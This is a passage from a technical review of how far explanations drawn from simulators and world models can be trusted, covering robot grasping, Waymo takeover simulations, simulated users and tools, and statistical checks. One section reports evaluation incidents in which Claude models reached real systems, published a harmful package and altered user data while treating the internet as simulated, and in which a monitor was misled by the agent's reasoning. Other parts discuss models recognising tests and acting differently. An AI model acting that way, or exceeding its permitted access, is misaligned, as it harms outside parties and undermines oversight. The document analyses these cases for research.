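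For lookahead explanations, invented successes are worse than a uniform overestimate of the same size, which cancels out when actions are compared. A model that lets an object jump into the gripper raises the predicted success rate of careless grasps much more than that of careful ones, which would usually have succeeded anyway. Suppose a quick grasp works 40% of the time and a slow one 90%, and the model turns four out of five failures into successes. The predicted rates are then 88% and 98%. The slow grasp's advantage shrinks from 50 points to 10, and if the quick grasp saves some time, the explanation may now present it as the better choice.

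### Training on failures and on altered actions

The X Square Robot Team added recordings of failures to their training data. In some, a human operator takes over as soon as the robot makes a mistake and corrects it from there. In others, the robot first completes its mistake. The operator then puts everything back where it was just before the error and performs the action correctly. This gives two recordings that start from nearly the same situation but differ in the robot's movements, so a world model can predict both outcomes only if it takes those movements into account.

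Such pairs are real examples of what a contrastive explanation describes. The team treats them as approximate matches rather than exact counterfactuals, because an operator can't perfectly restore an object's position and its contact with the gripper.

The team also trained the model with rewards for following the commanded movements and staying consistent over time. They deliberately left out a reward for completing the task, which could have taught the model to generate more successes. Their score for how well the video responds to different commands rose from 0.264 to 0.290. No separate test measures how much the recordings of failures helped, and the finished model still generated successes for 45 of 332 real failures.

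Recording failures on real robots is expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, found a way to improve a world model without any new recordings:

1. Take a recorded movement and shift its end point, so that the gripper may now miss the object.
2. Let the world model generate several videos of the altered movement. Nobody knows what would really have happened, so there is no correct video to compare them with.
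3. Score the videos with a second AI model, which has learned from human labels to spot visible errors, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it.
4. Adjust the world model so that it generates fewer videos with such errors.

They tested the result on 160 altered movements. Three people inspected each video, and the majority decided whether it contained an error:

| World model | Errors in objects | Errors in interactions |
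| --- | --- | --- |
| Genie Envisioner | 43.75% | 54.38% |
| EnerVerse-AC | 49.38% | 48.12% |
| DreamDojo | 12.50% | 16.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 3.75% | 7.50% |
| DreamTrue before step 4 | 31.88% | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after step 4 | 3.12% | 6.25% |

The number of videos with interaction errors fell from 77 to 10 out of 160. People judged the final videos, so the improvement can't be explained by the world model learning to fool the AI judge. But GE-Sim 2.0 did nearly as well without this method, with 12 faulty videos.

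A video without visible errors can still be wrong. If the gripper just misses a block and the block stays on the table, the video looks fine, even if a real gripper would have caught the block. GE-Sim 2.0 illustrates the difference. It produced few visible errors here, but on RoboTwin it had almost no success in predicting the stage at which different policies fail. (Zhang and colleagues had adapted it to a different robot, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

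Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether DreamTrue predicts the right outcomes. They had the world model generate videos from 240 action sequences that four policies had produced in RoboTwin. The predicted success rates differed from the simulator's by 7.08 percentage points on average, compared with 12.92 for a baseline model, which often showed failed grasps as successes. DreamTrue's rates were only 0.42 points too high overall, which suggests that it didn't simply replace invented successes with invented failures.

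The test was easier than a closed-loop test because the actions were fixed in advance, so the policies could not react to errors in the video. The correct answers also came from a simulator, so it is still unknown how much the method would improve predictions about a real robot.

### World models for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to build world models for agents that act through text, such as a language model that shops on a website. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, want to use logs of what other agents did to estimate how well a new agent would do, without running it on real websites, where it could cost money or do irreversible damage. As in the robot trials, the agent and the world model take turns. The model generates the next page in compressed numerical form, the agent chooses an action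 such as a search or a click, and the model generates what follows. Another part of the system predicts the reward.

Language models can also generate the next page as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an early mistake affects the rest of the page. Liu and colleagues' model generates the whole page at once to avoid this, though errors can still carry over to the next page. They report that it ranks agents correctly on several benchmarks. As the Veo trials showed, a correct ranking doesn't mean the predicted success rates are right.

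The logs come from other agents, so the simulation could drift into situations that the new agent would rarely reach. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues steer the simulation towards pages on which the new agent would probably act as the logs show. The new agent's habits therefore affect what the simulated website does, which is another reason to expect this method to distort success rates.

Suppose a click leads to a product page half the time and to an error page the other half. On the product page, both the logged agents and the new one always click "buy". On the error page, there are ten links, and all agents choose among them at random. The method multiplies each page's probability by the average probability that the new agent gives to the logged action. That is 1 for the product page and 0.1 for the error page, so the simulated chance of reaching the product page becomes

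0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

On the real website it is still 50%. If buying the product counts as success, the estimate is almost twice the true rate. Dividing by the probability that the logged agents gave to their actions would remove the distortion, but Liu and colleagues don't know those probabilities. They leave out the division and argue that this keeps the simulation close to the logged data. They also vary the strength of the steering, so the effect may be smaller than in this example. The estimate could also be too low if the agent is most predictable on pages where it fails.

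This matters more for an explanation than for a ranking. If the steering inflates every agent's score by a similar amount, the best agent still comes first. But the explanation "it clicks here because that leads to the product page" would misdescribe how the website behaves. The agent also receives the generated page as a numerical translation from an adapter rather than as text, and it may choose differently when it sees the actual page. The explanation would then be unfaithful to the agent too.

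### The level that an explanation needs

Which of these tests a world model has to pass depends on the claim. "This policy usually pours the water successfully" is a claim about a success rate, and a trial like the one with the Veo simulator would be enough to check it if it compares the rates themselves as well as the ranking. "The robot will spill the water this time" requires agreement on single episodes, as in *WALL-SS*. But lookahead explanations are meant to explain why an action was chosen, so most of them include a reason, such as that the robot tilts the bottle slowly because the water would otherwise miss the cup. For these, the world model has to get the reason right too.

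Suppose someone uses a world model to explain why a robot takes the corridor instead of the ramp, and the model generates a video in which the robot goes up the ramp and hits a parked cart. In reality, the robot would have slipped. The model correctly predicts that the trip would fail, so it passes a test that checks single episodes. The building manager then has the cart removed and sends the robot up the ramp, where it slips.

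The evidence from real robots at this level comes from two tasks on one humanoid. It compares how often whole runs fail in a certain way, but doesn't test what a different action would have led to at a given moment. Researchers could test this with the recordings in which an operator goes back to just before a mistake and acts differently, if they kept some of those recordings out of the training data. Until they do, an engineer should treat a reason taken from generated video as a hypothesis about the real robot, especially if it depends on what happens when the robot touches something.

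## Reports from road vehicles and language-model agents

Once a system is in use, people usually see only one of the two futures that an explanation compares. The evidence consists of reports of what happened and what investigators think would have happened otherwise. These reports can show that a kind of error occurs outside the laboratory, and sometimes how it arose. They can't show how often it occurs, because somebody selected the cases. They also rarely isolate a cause, because nobody held the other conditions fixed. Many come from the companies that built the systems.

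### What would have happened without the safety driver

When a company tests a self-driving car on public roads, a trained operator often sits behind the wheel and takes over if a situation looks dangerous. Engineers then want to know whether the car would have crashed without the takeover, which is an individual counterfactual. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving company Waymo answered this for its cars near Phoenix, Arizona:

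1. Take the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Run the driving software on the recorded sensor data to simulate where the car would have gone.
2. Replay all other road users exactly as recorded, and check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with one of them.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with the output of a model of how people avoid collisions. The simulated person brakes or swerves after a response time, within human limits.
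4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from their speeds and the angle of impact.

In step 1, the engineers used the software version that was driving at the time, so the simulation should represent the agent fairly accurately. A newer version would have been misleading because the company had already used these takeovers to improve it. Most of the doubt is about how the simulation represents the other road users.

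More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The report covers 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 miles without, and it lists 47 contacts, including very minor ones:

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |
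| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

In two of the simulated cases, a milder contact actually happened. The rear-end contacts are mostly real, probably because an operator can do little about a car coming from behind. The angled contacts are nearly all simulated. Five of the eight most severe contacts, those in which an airbag opened or would have opened, are also simulated. Most of the report's evidence about serious crashes therefore depends on the simulation.

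### How other road users would have reacted

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who isn't about to cross. The operator takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If engineers then simulate the car slowing down and replay the other driver's recorded path behind it, they may see a collision that a real driver would have avoided by braking.

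A fraction of a second in a driver's response time can decide whether a simulation ends in a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 54 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after 1 second, the second car stops 5 metres short of the first. If the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, it hits the first car at about 20 km/h. If the second car follows its recorded path at constant speed, it hits at 54 km/h. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that response times vary between people and can affect whether simulated vehicles make contact. For simplicity, they used models that give a single response to each situation, but they suggest assigning probabilities to several responses as an improvement.

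In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way at night, and they judged from the driving that its driver was badly impaired or tired. They therefore assumed that the driver would not react at all. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops in its lane and the other car hits it at 29 mph. The assumption is plausible, but the simulated collision depends on it.

The procedure is also better at removing false collisions than at finding missed ones, because the engineers apply the model of human reactions only after the replay shows an overlap. Suppose a truck driver stops on seeing the operator brake. In the replay, the simulated car never brakes, but the truck still stops and the car passes safely in front of it. The engineers see no overlap, so they don't model what the truck driver would have done if the car hadn't braked. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some cases without simulated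 contact might really have ended in a collision, for example if another driver had been distracted.

Researchers outside Waymo have made different choices about whether other vehicles in a simulation should replay a fixed path or react. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) keeps the other vehicle on its predetermined path. *DRARL* (2025), which studies how to improve driving policies after takeovers, warns that a policy trained against such replays can overfit to one recorded path and become more dangerous, and it uses driver models that react instead. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* defends replay for about the first second, because drivers need roughly that long to notice a change and respond.

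In June, Waymo (2026) presented the Reference Driver, a model of how a careful and competent person responds to a conflict in traffic. The company uses it as a benchmark for its own cars. It would be a poor guide to what the other driver would have done in a particular near-miss, because that driver may not have been careful or competent. In all eight of the most severe contacts in the 2020 report, another road user had broken a rule or driven carelessly.

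### Whether anyone checked these answers

Schwall and colleagues do not report comparing any simulated outcome with a real one. Nobody can make that comparison for a single takeover, because the operator intervened, so nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. The researchers could check only parts of the simulation, and they calibrated its reaction models on recorded human collisions and near-collisions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes closed-course tests the company uses to confirm the simulator's assumptions about its own car. Neither check shows what a particular road user would have done. Even on a test track, Fremont and colleagues often failed to reproduce the dangers they had seen in simulation.

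A later Waymo study was even harder to check. The company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and replaced a human driver with its software. According to Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021), the software failed to avoid or soften a crash only when another vehicle struck its car from behind. The article notes that the assessment was not independent.

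Cars without an operator have nobody to take over, so their crashes can be counted without simulating what would have happened. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles of this kind through December 2025 and compares the crash rates with those of human drivers. This record can't be used to check the earlier simulations, because the software has changed since 2019. A record from the same software could in principle show whether simulated contacts were about as frequent as real ones, but not which of the 29 simulated contacts would have happened.

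### Simulated users

Language-model agents answer customers, edit files and run programs. Testing them on real customers is slow and can do damage, so developers often have another language model play the user or the tools. Alignment audits, which look for actions that developers or users wouldn't want, use the same technique. One language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone and everything else in it, and another judges what the agent did. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) points out that the auditor is then the simulator, and that the audit is valid only if the agent behaves as it would in real use.

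Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference between simulated and real users. They recruited 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, and tested one agent with these people and with 31 simulated users on the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

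The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people. They gave more details at once, were more polite, and were less likely to protest when something went wrong. For example, 29.0% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those from GPT-4o. On an index of similarity to real users, from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users did no better. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers behave, some features of its behaviour became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

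A difference between the simulator and the world can reverse a contrastive claim. Suppose an agent can ask a customer for five details at once or one at a time. A simulated customer politely answers all five, so asking for them at once looks quicker. A real customer may answer only one and get annoyed, so asking one at a time could be quicker.

The simulator's test for success can also be wrong. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in exactly the expected state. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful.

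Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and measured the calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For users in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points, but the average success rates differed by only 4.8 points. The agent averaged 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users, the latter because of how the researchers chose the tasks. On tasks it never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those it completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

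The first difference is partly due to how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the tasks were probably labelled "impossible" by chance. Selection doesn't explain the second difference, but three tasks per level is a very small sample.

The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers (39.4% compared with 50.6%). Across all 115 retail tasks, replacing the Claude model that simulated the user with another Claude model raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

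### Simulated tools

Simulated tools are easier to check than simulated users, because researchers can send the same request to the real service and the simulated one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Before each comparison, the researchers reconstructed the real service's state in the simulator, which made this close to a paired trial. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages. One that had also learned from the tools' behavior reproduced the specific error codes and formats, and its replies were about three times as similar to the real ones. The difference matters because agents often use error messages to decide what to do next.

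Two other studies measured the effect on whole tasks. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), agents performed nearly as well with a model trained to imitate online services as with the real services, but significantly worse when GPT-4o simulated the services without such training. *Gecko* (2026) tested whether a language model can tell from a run if the agent completed its task. The model recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with either. Runs with simulated tools can thus be good enough for judging many outcomes. But these were ordinary tasks, in which the agent had little reason to behave differently if the tools were simulated.

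### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is in a test and act differently for that reason. The simulator then changes the agent's choice of action as well as the consequences. Simulated images also changed how a robot policy behaved when Jain and colleagues tested it, but that policy simply did worse with unfamiliar pictures. A language model can work out that nobody will get hurt and treat this as a reason to act. Even a perfect simulation of the consequences wouldn't prevent this if something else revealed the test.

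Suppose an agent deletes a database during an audit, and the auditor explains that deletion was the quickest way to finish the task. If the agent deleted it because it had concluded that the database was fake, the explanation is unfaithful. It may also lead the auditor to predict wrongly that the agent would delete a real database.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

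These scores measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether it acts on the answer. They also depend partly on style. All the models found transcripts written by Claude models more realistic, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They note that recognizing a test can distort its results in either direction, since a model may behave well because someone is watching or badly because nothing is at stake.

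*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In one study it reviews, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of several freely downloadable models and found little effect on their behaviour in benchmarks. In another, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of safety training may have come from recognising the test. In a third, models trained on documents describing how tests work then scored as safer without mentioning a test, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised one.

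*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

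### Making audits more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism* cites earlier work in which audit transcripts looked less realistic than matching real ones in 95% of comparisons. The paper tests letting the auditor criticise and revise its own drafts, and giving it the software framework that real agents use. Both narrowed the gap in realism, and revision also made models less likely to mention being tested. But when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts from one of the better versions were judged more realistic in only 28% of comparisons.

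The revised audits also brought out less worrying behaviour than a baseline with the same computing budget. The less realistic audits may have exaggerated the problem because models misbehaved when they detected the test, or the auditor may have removed the pressure that would have revealed a real tendency to misbehave. A realism score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Another approach is to start from a real recording. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes public recordings of ordinary coding sessions and lets an auditor continue them. A related method, LURE, replays a real session and adds a single request that tests the agent's alignment. Waymo's takeover simulations likewise use the real history up to one moment and simulate what follows. The recording makes the beginning convincing, but someone still has to invent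 how the files, tools and people respond to what the agent does next.

It also helps to know whether a model recognises a test by the software or by the task. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent in its test software. If a model recognises these as tests, the software is probably the cause, but if it recognises only the invented sabotage scenarios, the cause is probably the task.

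### Tests with a connection to real systems

In 2026, several tests failed in the opposite way. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation, but the models could reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four such incidents, across seven runs of four Claude models. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The testers told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Others got into real organisations' systems, and one of them copied and changed user data.

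The company's first review covered about 141,000 runs and missed one of the four incidents, so even a large search doesn't give a reliable count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these cases from one that the UK institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The testers described the environment incorrectly, so any explanation that relied on their description was also wrong about the consequences of the model's actions. Someone who trusted the instructions would have explained that the model published the package because a computer in the exercise would install it, with no effect on anyone outside. A more detailed simulation of the fictional company wouldn't have corrected this, because the error was about the boundary between the exercise and the real world.

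The same false account can mislead a monitor. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems, a language model that looks for dangerous actions, on the record of the published package. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it couldn't read the agent's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

### Two readings of the models' conduct

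Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure. The testers had instructed the models to attack a target and told them they had no internet access. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic-looking company is no clear sign that something is wrong. On this reading, the models "arguably reasonably" concluded that everything they found was part of the exercise.

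In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation. It now sees two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and a reckless willingness to continue. The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published the package. The investigators showed a fresh copy of the model each reply it had received from its surroundings, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

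This comparison overstates the bias somewhat. The investigators asked the copies directly, whereas the original model didn't address the question in 27% of its actions. The copies also saw each reply without the earlier context, including the testers' assurance, which a sensible reader would give some weight. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each clue is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The model should be 96% sure after one clue, but only 9% sure after five independent clues. The real clues were not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation might produce all of them. Still, the run had almost 1,900 actions, and the conclusion that the internet was simulated became harder to defend as it went on.

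A second experiment is more damaging to the reasonable reading. The investigators went back to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. So the false account did contribute, since certainty made a difference, but mere doubt did not make the model stop. (In the longer reruns, another Claude model played the tools, so this evidence also comes partly from a simulator.)

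The other models don't fit either reading in quite the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When the investigators added a notice forbidding access, the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped much later when it recognised a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its target became unreachable, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

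In July, Anthropic explained the models' actions by their stated belief that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims from the models' words alone. Readings of Mythos 5's internal activations hinted at unspoken doubts, but the company considers that evidence weak. If the doubts were real, the July explanation was wrong about the agent as well as relying on a false picture of the environment.

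Anthropic suggests that the bias may come from training. Many of the environments its models train in are simulations, so the models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

To see how newer models would behave, the company rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, which was true this time. The rates therefore don't show what the newer models would do on the real internet. Anthropic has also agreed to let the evaluation group METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to the original transcripts.

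## Checking an explanation against the real environment

An engineer who wants to know in advance whether to trust an explanation can plan a test, whereas someone investigating a past incident is limited to what the logs contain. For example, a kitchen robot can pick up a cup around the body or by the handle, and a simulator produces this explanation: "The robot grips the cup around the body because the gripper will then hold the cup within four seconds. It would drop the cup if it gripped the handle."

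### Turning the explanation into predictions

In this form the explanation is hard to prove wrong, because a lenient judge could still call it holding if the gripper lifts the cup after five seconds, or lifts it and drops it at once. The engineer therefore has to define "hold" by something a camera can measure, with a time limit and a tolerance. For example, the cup must stay at least 2 cm above the table, with its centre at most 5 cm from the gripper's, for one second, starting within the first four seconds.

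Signal temporal logic is a notation for timed claims like this. As Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, explain, it also measures by how much a run meets or misses the claim. For the cup, the margin works as follows:

1. At each instant, take the cup's height minus 2 cm, and 5 cm minus its distance from the gripper. Keep the smaller number.
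2. For each possible starting time, find the lowest value over the next second, because the cup has to stay up throughout.
3. Take the highest of these values over the first four seconds, because one good second is enough.

A positive margin means the gripper held the cup. Suppose the margin is 3 cm in the simulator and 0.5 cm in reality. The forecast was right, but the real cup nearly slipped, and a yes-or-no result would not show this.

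The explanation contains a forecast, a contrastive claim and an individual counterfactual, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Prediction to write down before the run | Real evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | With the body grip, the cup passes the test in 85% of attempts | Runs of the policy from matching starts |
| Contrastive claim | The body grip passes at least 10 percentage points more often than the handle grip | Attempts with the grip chosen at random |
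| Individual counterfactual | On this attempt, the handle grip would have failed | Only approximate: put everything back and try the handle |

The engineer should fix these predictions before the first real run, along with the number of runs and a rule for spoiled ones, such as those where someone bumps the table. Otherwise the engineer may be tempted to change a prediction of four seconds to five after seeing the results. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a test of a published world model, Singh's (2026) procedure was to commit each decision rule to a timestamped public record before collecting the data. When Singh found that one rule had been recorded 2.9 hours after its runs finished, Singh withdrew the claim that it had been fixed in advance.

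### Replaying recorded actions

The easiest check requires no new real runs. An investigator can take the commands the real arm received on an earlier attempt, replay them in the simulator from the same starting scene, and compare what happens to the cup in each case. The replay doesn't run the policy, so any difference must come from the simulator's dynamics, an inexact copy of the scene, or chance.

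In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked a world model against the real environment for a robot that pushes blocks out of a wooden tower. They replayed the actions of eight failed attempts in the model, five times each. The average colour error per pixel rose by a factor of 1.74, from 6.8 in the first quarter of a replay to 11.8 in the last. An AI judge correctly found no success in any of the 40 videos, though replays of the same attempt are not independent tests.

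Pixel error is a poor measure for checking an explanation, because a slipping cup may change very few pixels. The robot's head camera had the best image-quality score, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its static background. In their tabletop curling test, a real stone stopped at the centre of the target, but an earlier version of the world model moved it to the edge, which would change the game's score. The engineer should compare the cup's height over time and the moment it leaves the table in the simulator and the real environment.

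A replay can't show how the policy would react to the simulator's images. If the simulated cup looks odd, the policy may reach for something else, and the replay would never reveal it. Replays can also be too harsh. If the simulated cup is 5 mm out of place, a policy that sees this may correct for it, while the recorded commands simply miss. And a replay covers only the action that the robot took, so it provides no evidence about the handle. (CrystalBox's test on held-out traces had a similar gap, because the recorded network could not react to the controller.)

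### What logs can refute

Sometimes the logs do include the alternative. Suppose a human operator often took over and chose the grip, perhaps preferring the handle when the cup looked greasy, and the logs don't record how the cup looked. The success rate in the logs can then be misleading, as with the operator who checked the ramp each morning.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that such logs can refute a simulator but can't certify it unless the engineer assumes that nothing hidden influenced the choice of action. Suppose the operator used the handle on 60% of attempts and the cup held in 90% of those, so that these successes make up 54% of all attempts. Nobody knows whether the handle would have worked on the other 40%. If it would have failed every time, its success rate across all attempts would be 54%, and if it would always have worked,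 94%. More logs of the same kind would not narrow this range. A simulator that predicts 30% must therefore be wrong, while one that predicts 70% may be right or wrong.

Cornish and colleagues applied a more refined version of these limits to Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, using records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The records contradicted Pulse on 10 of the 14 quantities they examined. For example, Pulse consistently gave skin temperatures that were too low and blood glucose levels that were too high. Comparing the simulated and recorded values directly would have been misleading. In one case, the bicarbonate levels were fairly close, yet the records refuted the simulator within the first hour, while in another the levels were further apart and the records did not refute it.

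### Running the policy in both environments

To test the forecast, engineers can run the policy in a closed loop both in the simulator and on the real robot, starting from matching conditions, as the X Square Robot Team did for *WALL-SS*. Engineers should also record how each failure happened, because Zhang and colleagues found that world models often get this wrong.

Real runs from the same start can end differently. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues name small changes in lighting and object placement as causes. To reduce the mismatch between simulated and real results, they used the same random seed for the policy in both environments. They also ran the simulation from 20 positions within a 2 cm square around the real one and used the average score, rather than a single success or failure, as the forecast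 for each real attempt.

The engineer should also run the real robot twice from each start to measure how often the two outcomes match. If the gripper holds the cup in 80% of attempts whatever the start, two real runs agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Always forecasting "it will hold" would be right 80% of the time, although that forecast contains no information about which attempts fail. Scoring forecasts by simple agreement therefore rewards overconfidence. A better score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the gripper holds the cup and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and here a forecast of 80% scores 0.16, while a forecast of certain success scores 0.20.

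### How many trials are enough

Suppose the simulator and the real robot disagree on a fraction d of attempts. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent trials is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials | Disagreements | Upper limit for the disagreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 31% |
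| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Twenty agreements in twenty trials look impressive, but the simulator could still be wrong about one attempt in seven.

The trials must be independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the explanation. Ten explanations of moments in the same run are closer to one trial than to ten. Singh counted only non-overlapping stretches of recording, which left four for some comparisons. Even if all four point the same way, the p-value in the test Singh used is 1/8, which is too high to rule out chance.

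### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Fifty-nine real attempts take a lot of time, whereas simulated ones are cheap. Badithela and colleagues combine the two using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

average of N additional simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over n pairs

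The second part, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose the simulated gripper holds the cup in 70% of 1,000 additional attempts. In 60 paired attempts, the gripper holds the cup 45 times in the simulator (75%) and 51 times in reality (85%). The rectifier is the 10-point difference, and adding it to 70% gives an estimate of 80%. This is below the 85% in the real trials because those 60 starts were slightly easier than usual in the simulator.

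The method requires that:

- the situations are independent draws from the range that the engineer cares about
- the engineer picks at random which of them to test for real
- each real trial has a simulated copy
- the score has known limits, such as 0 and 1.

With this method, an inaccurate simulator widens the confidence interval, but the interval still contains the true rate as often as it should.

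The simulator helps only if the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do. When simulated and real results vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5. Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation was 0.72, consistent with this rule, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points.

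Across four starting positions, a second policy had a correlation of 0.59 and savings of over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted little except that one position was hard, so the correlation of 0.59 would have been falsely reassuring for an explanation about any of the other three.

Their experiment only approximately met the first requirement, because the objects in the additional simulations came from a separate library of 3D models. They also estimated only average performance. To check a contrastive claim, an engineer could apply the method to each grip separately, but an interval 16 points wide is too coarse for many contrasts.

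### Tossing a coin between two actions

A coin toss can be used to test the claim that the body grip is better. In each trial, the policy runs until it is about to choose a grip, the coin picks the body or the handle, and the policy makes all later decisions itself. This matches the definition of the action value Q. Because the coin decides, grease or any other hidden condition can't systematically bias the comparison towards one grip.

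Suppose the gripper holds the cup in 18 of 20 attempts by the body and 12 of 20 by the handle. The difference is 30 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 55. The body grip is probably better, but how much better is unclear. If the true rates were 90% and 80%, the engineer would need about 200 attempts with each grip for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking a predicted difference between two grips usually takes far more trials than checking the forecast for one. Trials are most useful where the predicted difference is not much larger than the combined error of the two forecasts, because simulator error could then make the worse grip look better.

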